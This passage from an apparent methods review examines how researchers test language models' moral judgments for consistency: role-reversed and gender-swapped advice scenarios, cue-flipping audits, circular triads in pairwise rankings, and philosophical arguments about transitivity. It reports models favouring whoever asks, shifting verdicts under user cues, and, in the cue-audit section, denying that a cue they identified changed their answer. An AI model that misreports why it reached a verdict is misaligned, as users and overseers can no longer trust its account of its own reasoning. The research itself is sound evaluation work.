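### When the retelling changes the facts

A both-sides test works only if both versions describe the same event, and an automatic rewrite often changes the event. In one of Cheng and colleagues' pairs, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. In the rewritten version, the niece asks whether she was wrong to feel disappointed after three weeks at her aunt's house. These questions are about different acts, so a model can consistently say that neither person was wrong. It can be acceptable for the aunt to withhold a gift and for the niece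 to be disappointed about it.

A rewrite can also add an excuse. Klem and Peters quote a post in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewrite, the mother tells the story and describes a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. If she did need the night off, that counts in her favor, and the original post may not have mentioned it.

Wang checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The 48% average is therefore probably too high. Klem and Peters's rates probably are too, because they drew their pairs from the same collection. The differences between app and API are more reliable, because every model received the same pairs through both.

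A tester can guard against this by listing the facts before writing either version. For Ann and Ben, the facts might be that she read his messages, she suspected a debt, he had lied about money before, and he had asked her never to touch his phone. Someone who hasn't seen the list then extracts the facts from each version. If Ben's version omits his earlier lie, the tester fixes or drops the pair. Both versions should also end with the same question, such as "Who is more at fault for this quarrel, Ann or Ben?", so that the act being judged can't change.

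In the strictest design, the tester writes one neutral account in the third person and adds a final sentence, either "I am Ann" or "I am Ben". Nothing else differs, so any flips in the verdict beyond the noise floor must come from who is asking. But real people don't write neutral accounts. Ben may leave out his lie, and Ann may not know why he borrowed the money. A chatbot that hears two different stories can clear both tellers without contradicting itself, although it would do better to add that its answer depends on hearing only one side. Testers who want to know how often this happens should run both the neutral design and one in which each person tells their own version. The neutral design measures favoritism toward the asker, and the difference between the two results shows how much the slanted telling adds.

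### One template for men and women

Another way to avoid rewriting is to write each story once, with blanks for the parties. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 invented conflicts that tests whether models judge men and women alike for the same misconduct. In every story the person who misbehaved is the one asking for advice, so a tendency to side with the asker affects both versions equally.

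The researchers first fixed the type of conflict, its severity and the narrator's tone. Several language models then wrote scenarios for each combination, calling the parties only "aggressor" and "victim". Other models rejected scenarios that hinted at either party's sex, seemed unrealistic, had the wrong severity or lacked a clear wrong. The remaining scenarios became first-person posts. Experts screened the posts, and a program filled in the blanks. In one post, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and spends the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version starts with "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other starts with "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

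Ten models answered the posts in their own words. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each answer on six measures, including the number of punitive words, the share of the text that showed empathy for the narrator, and whether the answer put all the blame on the narrator. The models put all the blame on male narrators more often than on female ones, by an average of 23 percentage points in intimate conflicts and 6 points in public ones, such as disputes with coworkers or strangers.

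| Model | Intimate: man | Intimate: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Average of all ten | 82.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

All ten models blamed men more in both kinds of conflict. Kimi's small gap in intimate conflicts may not mean that it is fairer, because it blamed nearly everyone and had little room to blame men more. In Hu and colleagues' results on Chinese sentencing, however, models that were harsher on women outnumbered those that were harsher on men, so the tendency to blame men in relationship advice may not carry over to criminal cases.

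Si and colleagues ran each prompt once and had no control pairs with trivial edits, so they didn't measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. This hardly matters for the intimate conflicts, since random variation pushes scores up as often as down and can't produce a 23-point gap over hundreds of pairs. It matters more for some of the public results. If about half of the 1,298 scenarios are public, and each answer either assigns full blame or doesn't, GPT-5.4's 2.6-point gap could be due to chance if more than about 11% of its pairs flip. The researchers' significance tests don't settle this, because they cover only four of the six measures and leave out full blame.

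The scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the ten models under test, and its own answers blamed men more. It may therefore score the same words as more blaming when an answer mentions "your girlfriend". Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and the direction of the gap matched in 97.5% of comparisons. But GPT-5.4's own answers showed nearly the same lean, so the two scorers could share a bias. Three people provided a better check by comparing 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's sex. The scorer's result for which answer assigned more blame, or that neither did, matched their majority in 78% of pairs. The scorer also had to rate full blame from 0 to 100 rather than as yes or no, so "90.2%" may be an average rating and not a share of answers.

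The gap in intimate conflicts also has more than one possible source. In those stories the man and the woman trade places, which changes the sex of both the wrongdoer and the victim. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The gap is much smaller in the public conflicts, where only the narrator's sex changes, but the conflicts are different too. Adding same-sex couples would separate the two effects, as in the four versions of the quarrel about contact lenses. A tester could also run the original template with "my partner" and no mention of the narrator's sex. If GPT-5.4 then assigned full blame about 90% of the time, its gap would come from leniency toward women, and if it did so about 68% of the time, from harshness toward men. These tests would not settle the moral question of whether anything could justify treating men and women differently.

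### Pushing the verdict each way

A system can also look impartial until the prompt favors one side. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a cue to a moral choice and then reversing the cue. In the main task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death, for example three men or four women. It chooses once without a cue, once with a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" the men, and once with the same sentence about the women. Other cues appeal to the user's feelings, to a survey or to what a thoughtful assistant would do. A longer cue gives three examples in which the favored group was saved although it was smaller.

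Ideally the user's preference would change nothing. The audit also checks a weaker relation, that the two opposite cues should move the choice equally far. Let $r_0(A)$ be the odds of choosing group A without a cue and $r_A(A)$ the odds with a cue in A's favor, and likewise for B. The effect of each cue, and the asymmetry between them, are

$$s(A) = \ln\frac{r_A(A)}{r_0(A)}, \qquad s(B) = \ln\frac{r_B(B)}{r_0(B)}, \qquad \mathrm{Asym} = s(B) - s(A).$$

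Suppose a model saves each group half the time without a cue. When a user favors the men, it saves the men 60% of the time, and when a user favors the women, it saves the women 80% of the time. Then $s(A) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and $s(B) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the asymmetry is about 0.98. If equal numbers of users favor each group, the model saves the women in 60% of cases, although it would appear balanced in a test without cues.

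Blandfort and colleagues tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. They varied the group sizes, showed the options in both orders and repeated every choice eight times. Besides the rescue task, they used BBQ (a set of questions about social stereotypes) and DailyDilemmas (a set of everyday moral choices). They called a condition neutral if the choices made without a cue didn't differ detectably from an even split.

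| Task | Average change caused by a cue | Change between two runs without a cue | Neutral conditions with a significant asymmetry | The same after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue choices | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 8.8% | 3.4% |

The second column is a noise floor, measured in choice rates rather than flips, and the effects of the cues are 5 to 14 times as large. About 40% of the conditions that looked neutral in the first two tasks therefore had a hidden lean, and stricter definitions of neutrality gave similar rates. Hidden leans were much rarer in DailyDilemmas, the closest of the three tasks to a private quarrel. But its cues favored a value, such as honesty, that the options didn't name, and an even split is weaker evidence of neutrality when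 the options aren't interchangeable.

An asymmetry doesn't always reflect a prejudice. In the BBQ questions that ask which of two people has some bad trait, the models chose the poorer person 68% of the time when given no cue. They were much easier to push away from this stereotype than further toward it. A tester who looked only at this asymmetry might mistake it for a bias against the rich.

Some models moved against the cue. This accounted for 17.7% of the significant effects on the rescue choices and 10.5% of those on BBQ. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the BBQ figure was 73%. A model that moves against whichever side the user favors resembles the last row of the table for Ann and Ben, where the system blames the teller both times. Such a model isn't flattering the user, but its verdict still depends on who is asking.

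Asking the model whether the cue affected its answer doesn't reliably reveal the effect. Blandfort and colleagues asked models this after a sample of their choices. In 78% of the sampled choices that had moved significantly against the cue, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

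## Chaining pairwise comparisons

A chained test avoids the rewriting that causes many problems in role reversals, because the tester changes only which two cases the system compares. The test relation is transitivity, which rules out any *cycle*, a chain of verdicts that returns to its start, such as A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Some philosophers think a sound ranking can contain a cycle, but testers usually count one as an error.

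### Counting cycles

The tester chooses $n$ wrongs and asks the system which is worse in each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, or 42 questions if the tester asks about each pair in both orders. Using only one order can hide the fact that a system is ignoring what the wrongs are. Suppose the tester always lists the wrongs alphabetically and the system always picks the first one. It will rank arson above burglary, burglary above fraud and so on down to vandalism, with no cycles. If the tester reverses the order within each pair, the ranking reverses too.

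The smallest cycle has three members, and a tester who has asked about every pair can ignore longer cycles. Suppose a system compares four wrongs and judges A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than D, and D worse than A. If it also judges C worse than A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it instead judges A worse than C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning shows that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. A group of three wrongs is a *triad*, and a triad whose verdicts form a cycle is *circular*.

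Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a count of circular triads that Kendall and Smith devised to measure the reliability of human judges. Let $s_i$ be the number of other wrongs that the system judges milder than wrong $i$. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one wrong is worse than both of the others. Wrong $i$ is the worst of three in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triads, so adding these up gives the number of triads without a cycle. The rest are circular:

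$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The largest possible number of circular triads, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the observed number. Seven wrongs form 35 triads, of which at most 14 can be circular.

| Verdicts on seven wrongs | Milder wrongs, for each wrong | Circular triads | $\zeta$ |
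|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect ranking | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but the mildest wrong beats the worst | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Coin tosses | varies | 8.75 on average | 0.375 on average |
| Every wrong beats three others | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 14 | 0 |

The three verdicts in a triad can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so coin tosses would make 8.75 of the 35 triads circular on average. A system with a coefficient of 0.4 has done hardly better than that. In the table's second row, a single reversed verdict creates five cycles, one with each of the wrongs ranked between the two being compared. Reversing two neighbors in the ranking would create no cycles, only a slightly different ranking.

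Asking about every pair takes many queries when the list is long. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small language models as aids for deciding which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients doctors should see first. One of their datasets has 325 adults, who form 52,650 pairs. They asked about a random 40% of the pairs, which covers all three pairs in only 6.4% of triads ($0.4^3$). That is still about 360,000 triads, and the share of these that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads.

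A system can avoid cycles and still be useless, since it could draw a new random ranking at the start of each run and follow it throughout. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well the rankings from two runs agreed. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent within a run in all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B was the least consistent in three of them, but its rankings agreed best between runs in all four. A household's place in the queue could depend on which run was used with Llama, and on how someone resolved the cycles with Qwen.

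### What counts as a ranking when answers vary

Cycles can also come from random variation. Suppose a system has a fixed ranking of seven wrongs but departs from it 10% of the time on every pair. If the tester asks about each pair once, the probability that a given triad is circular is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$. On average, the tester will find about three circular triads among the 35.

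Psychologists had the same problem with people, who often choose differently when they face the same pair again. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) showed that the data from many studies designed to elicit intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. In a commentary on the study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that its index of intransitivity was not based on any model of how people choose, and they reclassified the participants using two established models.

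A tester therefore has to state in advance which probabilities count as a ranking. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the system judges $x$ worse than $y$. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three definitions of a ranking.

The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the system follows at least half the time on every pair, so $P_{xy} \geq 0.5$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$. The *high certainty model* raises the threshold to 0.9, so any system that satisfies it also satisfies the weak model.

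The *random utility model* allows several rankings. For each question, the system draws one of them at random and answers accordingly. If $\theta(R)$ is the probability of drawing ranking $R$, then

$$P_{xy} = \sum_{R:\ x \text{ above } y} \theta(R).$$

This mixture of rankings can't produce just any probabilities. A ranking with $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must also have $x$ above $z$. The draws with $x$ above $y$ and the draws with $y$ above $z$ overlap in a share of at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$, so $P_{xz}$ must be at least that large:

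$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

For three wrongs, a mixture exists if this holds however one assigns the letters to them.

Neither the weak utility model nor the random utility model implies the other. Let $x$ be a burglary, $y$ a fraud and $z$ a punch, and suppose that $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz}) = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4)$. The system usually judges the burglary worse than the fraud, the fraud worse than the punch, and the punch worse than the burglary. No single ranking fits these verdicts, so they violate the weak utility model. They satisfy the random utility model, because a panel of five judges, each with transitive preferences, could produce them if a clerk picked one judge at random for each question. Two judges rank the burglary worst, then the fraud, then the punch. The other three have the rankings fraud–punch–burglary, punch–burglary–fraud and punch–fraud–burglary. Three of the five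 then put the burglary above the fraud, three put the fraud above the punch, and only two put the burglary above the punch.

Now suppose the probabilities are $(1, 1, 0.5)$. The ranking burglary–fraud–punch fits the weak model, because the system follows it at least half the time on every pair. But no mixture of rankings fits, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put the burglary above the fraud and the fraud above the punch. Every ranking would then put the burglary above the punch, but the system ranks that pair this way only half the time.

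Without a definition of transitivity, testers can easily see an inconsistency that isn't there. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports an intransitive pattern in several models' choices between values. The models preferred tradition to conformity with a probability of 0.70 and conformity to stimulation with a probability of 0.80, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. These numbers just satisfy both the weak model and the mixture, since $0.70 + 0.80 - 0.50 = 1$. They violate only a stricter rule, *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires $P_{xz}$ to be at least as large as both $P_{xy}$ and $P_{yz}$.

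### Seven moral principles

In early 2026, Wasson and colleagues applied the three definitions to moral verdicts. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. The principles were authority, physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six one-sentence stories in which someone violates it. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and in another, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). They sorted the stories into six blocks, from most to least severe according to human raters, each containing one story per principle.

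The models had to choose the morally worse of two stories and answer only with its number. Seven stories make 21 pairs, which the researchers presented in both orders. Six blocks, two orders and five models give 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. The researchers calculated these by comparing the model's token probabilities for "1" and "2", rather than estimating them from repeated runs. This method excluded Claude, whose maker doesn't provide token probabilities.

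The two single-ranking models could be checked triad by triad. For the random utility model, the condition on triads is no longer sufficient when there are more than five items. With seven principles, the test instead used a computer to search for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

| Model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12) | Random utility (of 12) | Circular triads (of 420) | Blocks with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
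|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 | 4 of 30 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most sets show only weak or unstable orderings, and that only GPT-5.2 came close to the structure needed before asking whether a model weighs moral values well. The inconsistency looks milder when measured by the number of circular triads. The violations they list add up to 39 circular triads out of 2,100, or 1.9%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A set fails the weak model if even one of its 35 triads is circular, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had exactly one. The result also conflicts less with earlier work than it appears to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin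 and colleagues (2025) found cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triads for the largest models they tested, and GPT-5.2's rate here is 0.5%.

Random choices would almost never pass even the weak test. Of the roughly 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs, only the 5,040 rankings (0.24%) have no cycle. The 36 of 60 sets that passed are therefore good evidence that the models' choices are highly ordered. They aren't evidence that the order is moral, because a system that always chose the longer sentence would pass too.

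The low figure for the random utility model is harder to interpret, because a system can fail it by being too decisive. For example, the probabilities $(0.99, 0.99, 0.95)$ satisfy the high certainty model, but $0.99 + 0.99 - 0.95 = 1.03$, so no mixture produces them exactly. This happened in the study, where Llama 4 passed the high certainty test on one set and the random utility test on none. Since the researchers read the probabilities directly, they made no allowance for sampling error, and a set that missed by a few hundredths counted as a failure. The 13 passes out of 60 therefore show that exact mixtures are rare, but not that the remaining sets were chaotic.

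The models' rankings were mostly similar at the extremes. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and authority and loyalty took the last two places in 20. But the human raters had judged the physical-care story more severe than the loyalty story in every block, so the models may have ranked cruelty to animals above a tactless joke because it is a worse act, not because they rank the principle of care above the principle of loyalty.

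### When the order of the stories changes the ranking

Presenting the stories in the other order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block. This is a serious effect, because no moral principle could make the order relevant, but the measure counts even small differences. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek account for eight of the 26 changes. The ranking changed in seven of these, but no principle moved more than two places. In GPT-5.2's first block, for example, authority and sanctity only swapped places near the bottom.

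The other three models gave far more extreme results. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first place to sixth when the order changed. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok gave a ranking in both orders in five blocks, and in all five, one ranking is nearly the reverse of the other. A strong bias toward one position could contribute to this, as could a recording error that credited the answers in one order to the wrong stories, which would reverse a ranking exactly. It isn't possible to tell from the published rankings which explanation is right, so the figure of 26 needs checking against the raw data, which Wasson and colleagues have made public.

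An error that reversed every verdict in a set would not change the counts of 36, 8 and 13. It would reverse the ranking but neither create nor remove cycles, and mixed verdicts would still be mixed.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before inferring its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the random utility test. Those four models' rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the random utility test even though none of its twelve sets had.

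For example, suppose a model's probabilities of ranking burglary over fraud, fraud over punch, and burglary over punch are $(1, 1, 0.3)$ in one set and $(0.4, 0.4, 0.9)$ in another. The two sets form cycles in opposite directions, and neither fits a mixture. Their average, $(0.7, 0.7, 0.6)$, ranks the burglary above the fraud and the fraud above the punch. It fits both the weak model and a mixture, even though neither set of verdicts is consistent.

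Averaging over the two presentation orders favors the random utility model. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if the choices in both orders fit the model, their average does too, and the average can fit even when the separate orders don't. Averaging also tends to pull probabilities toward 0.5, and a system that splits evenly on every pair fits perfectly, as if it drew all rankings equally often. A system that always picks the first option chooses a given option with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average is exactly 0.5 on every pair and also fits perfectly.

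The weak model does not guarantee this, because the average of consistent sets can be circular. Wasson and colleagues give the example of $(0.9, 0.6, 0.9)$ and $(0.2, 0.9, 0)$, each of which fits a single ranking. Their average, $(0.55, 0.75, 0.45)$, is circular. Llama 4 seems to be a real example. Its averaged probabilities contain 11 circular triads out of 35, more than coin tosses would produce on average, while its twelve separate sets contain a total of 14 out of 420.

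The paper also reports that the averaged rankings matched none of the models' individual sets. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the averaged ranking of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, matches its fourth-block ranking in both orders, so its average wasn't purely an artefact.

The same problem affects earlier reassuring results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) analyzed 60,000 choices between gambles by ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests. But the researchers had first pooled the two presentation orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have passed every test. Testers should look for cycles in each order and each set of cases before averaging results.

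### People on the same test

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people for transitive moral preferences in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the study on which Wasson and colleagues modeled their own. All 28 satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. A model with tighter limits on how often a person could depart from a single ranking performed poorly. A statistical comparison favored the random utility model, in which people are uncertain but every ranking they draw on is transitive.

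The language models did much worse, with 60% of sets passing the weak test and 22% the random utility test. But the two studies didn't apply equally strict tests. Researchers can't read a person's choice probabilities directly, so they estimate them from a limited number of answers and allow for sampling error. A person whose true probabilities lie slightly outside the permitted region will usually still pass, while a language model with the same probabilities fails. The difference is probably real for Llama 4, which had cycles in eight of its twelve sets, but for GPT-5.2 it could come largely from the stricter test.

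People also differed from one another, though most put physical care first and loyalty last. The models' averaged rankings have the same first and last values. The separate sets don't support the conclusion that the models share a stable human hierarchy of values, though someone who saw only the averages could easily draw it.

### Models that judge other models' answers

The largest body of evidence on cycles comes from a different use of pairwise comparison. Developers often have one language model judge which of two chatbots answered better, then rank the chatbots by their wins. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took groups of three chatbots and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among their answers were intransitive. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

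GPT-4 Turbo's judgments formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when each chatbot was clearly better than the next, and on 8.5% when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% however close the chatbots were, near the 25% expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weaker judge couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so biases such as favoring one position decided most comparisons. Both judges are old, but the stronger one's cycles were more common in close cases, as flips are. A tester who includes only murder, burglary and littering may therefore find no cycles in a system that contradicts itself on three similar assaults.

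When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, the cycles disappeared, and no three of the 20 chatbots beat one another in a circle. A developer who looked only at average win rates would have missed the contradictions on individual instructions.

Other studies report much higher figures, partly because they count something else. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. It treats two answers as tied if the judge's preference changes with their order. It then counts every answer from which a chain of wins and ties leads to another answer and back, excluding groups in which all answers are tied. A single inconsistent preference can raise this rate to 100%. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best, only 5 of the 35 triads are circular, but all seven answers belong to the same loop. *TrustJudge*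 (2025) also counts cases in which A ties with B and B with C, but A doesn't tie with C. These rates can't be compared with Xu and colleagues' 4% to 8%.

A cycle also matters less when it involves options that have little bearing on the decision. If a court only wants to know which of seven offenses is the gravest, a cycle among the three mildest doesn't affect the answer. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a judge compared sets of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers counted how many prompts had cycles and how many had no answer that beat all the others. Both were common in large sets of answers. They became rarer, but still occurred, when the judge compared the answers separately on each item of a checklist.

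*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) analyzed models' choices between pairs of profiles for a kidney transplant. For every model analyzed, one profile beat all the others and also came first in the model's overall ranking. This was an easy test, however, because the eight profiles combine three traits with two values each, so a model with a favorite value for each trait will always prefer the profile with all three favorites.

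### One judge or several

The random utility model describes a system that behaves like a panel of judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether seven open models behave this way. One task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The models chose between all 1,225 pairs of 50 characters, with each pair shown in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

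The researchers first tested whether a model has one ranking and its inconsistencies are just noise. If a model gives each character a score, adds independent random noise to the two scores and picks the higher one, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated this rule more often than such noise could explain, and significant violations remained with the wording and order fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

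Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. Several rankings predicted the hidden choices at least as well as one did in most cases, and some of the largest gains were on the Moral Machine. The estimated number of rankings on the Moral Machine ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

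This finding doesn't contradict Wasson and colleagues' 13 of 60, because a mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing every probability exactly. It's less clear that the rankings amount to different moral outlooks, because the same method also found several rankings on questions with a known answer. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of US cities, two of its rankings put Denver third and the dominant one put it 41st, while the correct place is 19th. Those rankings reflect confusion about the facts, not different outlooks, and the same may be true of the moral rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the rankings represent.

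It makes little difference to a defendant whether the inconsistency comes from pluralism or confusion. He receives one verdict, which may come from a ranking that the system uses only a quarter of the time, and he can't learn from the average over thousands of cases which ranking produced it.

### With reasoning switched on

Wasson and colleagues had all five models answer without reasoning first, because their method uses the probabilities of the first token. Many people now use models that reason before they answer. Such a model might detect that its verdict on the burglary and the punch conflicts with a principle it would apply elsewhere. Its reasoning could also lead it to a different principle for each pair, which would produce more cycles.

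The most direct evidence comes from *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which tested several families of models, with and without reasoning, on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned. In one of the moral triads, the model compares telling a lie that saves someone's life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death. The lie is the only option in which nobody dies, so this triad is much easier than a choice between violations of loyalty and authority. The questions also covered money and gambles, where a model that reasons can calculate the expected gain of each option and rank the options by it, which it can't do for private quarrels.

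Other results are more mixed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a clear winner, but so did the models that don't reason. Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Max to think step by step before each comparison, and it still produced many loops. They don't report a rate without this instruction, so it is unclear whether the reasoning helped.

Nobody seems to have repeated Wasson and colleagues' test with reasoning turned on. Doing so would require repeated runs, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. About 100 runs per question would estimate each probability to within ten percentage points. With 42 questions in each of six blocks, that is 25,200 answers per model. The tester would then have to allow for sampling error, as researchers do with people. This would also make the comparison with the 28 human participants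 fairer.

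## Whether a sound ranking can run in a circle

A tester who counts every cycle as an error assumes that correct verdicts never form one. Ethicists and economists commonly assume this about "better than" and "worse than", but some philosophers reject it. In a few areas of law, valid rules put competing claims in a circle, so a system that reports a cycle there may be correct.

### The money pump

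The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a man whose preferences cost him money. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than the higher rank.

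Suppose Mr. S. starts as an assistant professor. The department head lets him become an associate professor for $25, and then a full professor for another $25. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers him that job for $25 more. If Mr. S. pays, he is back in his original job with $75 less, and the head can repeat the offers.

If Mr. S. knows about all three offers in advance, he can escape. He foresees that the full professorship would only lead him back to where he began, so he pays once for the associate professorship, which he prefers to his own job, and refuses the rest. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) answers with a pump that works even on people who look ahead. Mr. S. now holds the full professorship and knows that the head will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

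1. Pay $25 and remain a full professor.
2. Become an associate professor for free.
3. Become an assistant professor for free.

He reasons backward from the third offer, which he would accept. Refusing the second would therefore make him an assistant professor. He prefers to be an associate professor, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would then make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $25 and stay a full professor. He pays, although he could have kept the job for free by refusing all three offers.

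One objection is that Mr. S. may care about more than rank and money. Perhaps he would refuse the first offer because he dislikes paying for a job he could have kept for free. Gustafsson replies that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices can count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Testers face the same problem when a vendor says that a burglary compared with a fraud differs from a burglary compared with a punch, and the vendor needs to give a reason why the comparison matters.

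A system that ranks wrongs isn't buying anything, so nobody can pump money out of it directly. But Davidson and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't involve payments. They proposed that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and Mr. S. has no such choice. Similarly, if a prosecutor can pursue only the gravest of three offenses and the system has ranked them in a circle, the system will have judged some other offense worse than the one it picks.

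### Transitivity as a matter of meaning

In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) considers transitivity a fact of logic and argues that the relation "is Fer than" must be transitive for any property F. If someone says that one box is heavier than a second, the second heavier than a third, and the third heavier than the first, we conclude that the person misread the scale or doesn't know what "heavier" means. If "worse" works the same way, at least one verdict in any cycle is wrong.

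Broome's argument covers only comparatives. "Beats" in rock-paper-scissors isn't the comparative of any property, and rock, paper and scissors beat one another in a circle without contradiction. "Takes priority over" and "may be chosen instead of" aren't comparatives either. Asking which of two claims takes priority therefore tests a different relation from asking which of two acts is worse.

Larry Temkin, the best-known critic of transitivity, accepts that "better than" is, in one sense, transitive as a matter of logic. But he thinks that in another sense the better outcome is the one we have most reason to prefer, and that "better than" in this sense need not be transitive.

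### From agony to a hangnail

Rachels (1998) and Temkin support this claim with *spectrum arguments*, in which many small steps, each for the worse, seem to lead to something better. In one of Rachels's cases, one person could suffer a year of excruciating agony (A), slightly less intense pain for a hundred times as long (B), and so on, down to mild pain for $10^{50}$ years (Z). Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, uses a version in which the duration only doubles at each step. The table shows this version with invented intensity scores, which fall by three points at each step.

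| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| B | 77 | 2 | 154 |
| C | 74 | 4 | 296 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Y | 8 | 16,777,216 | 134,217,728 |
| Z | 5 | 33,554,432 | 167,772,160 |

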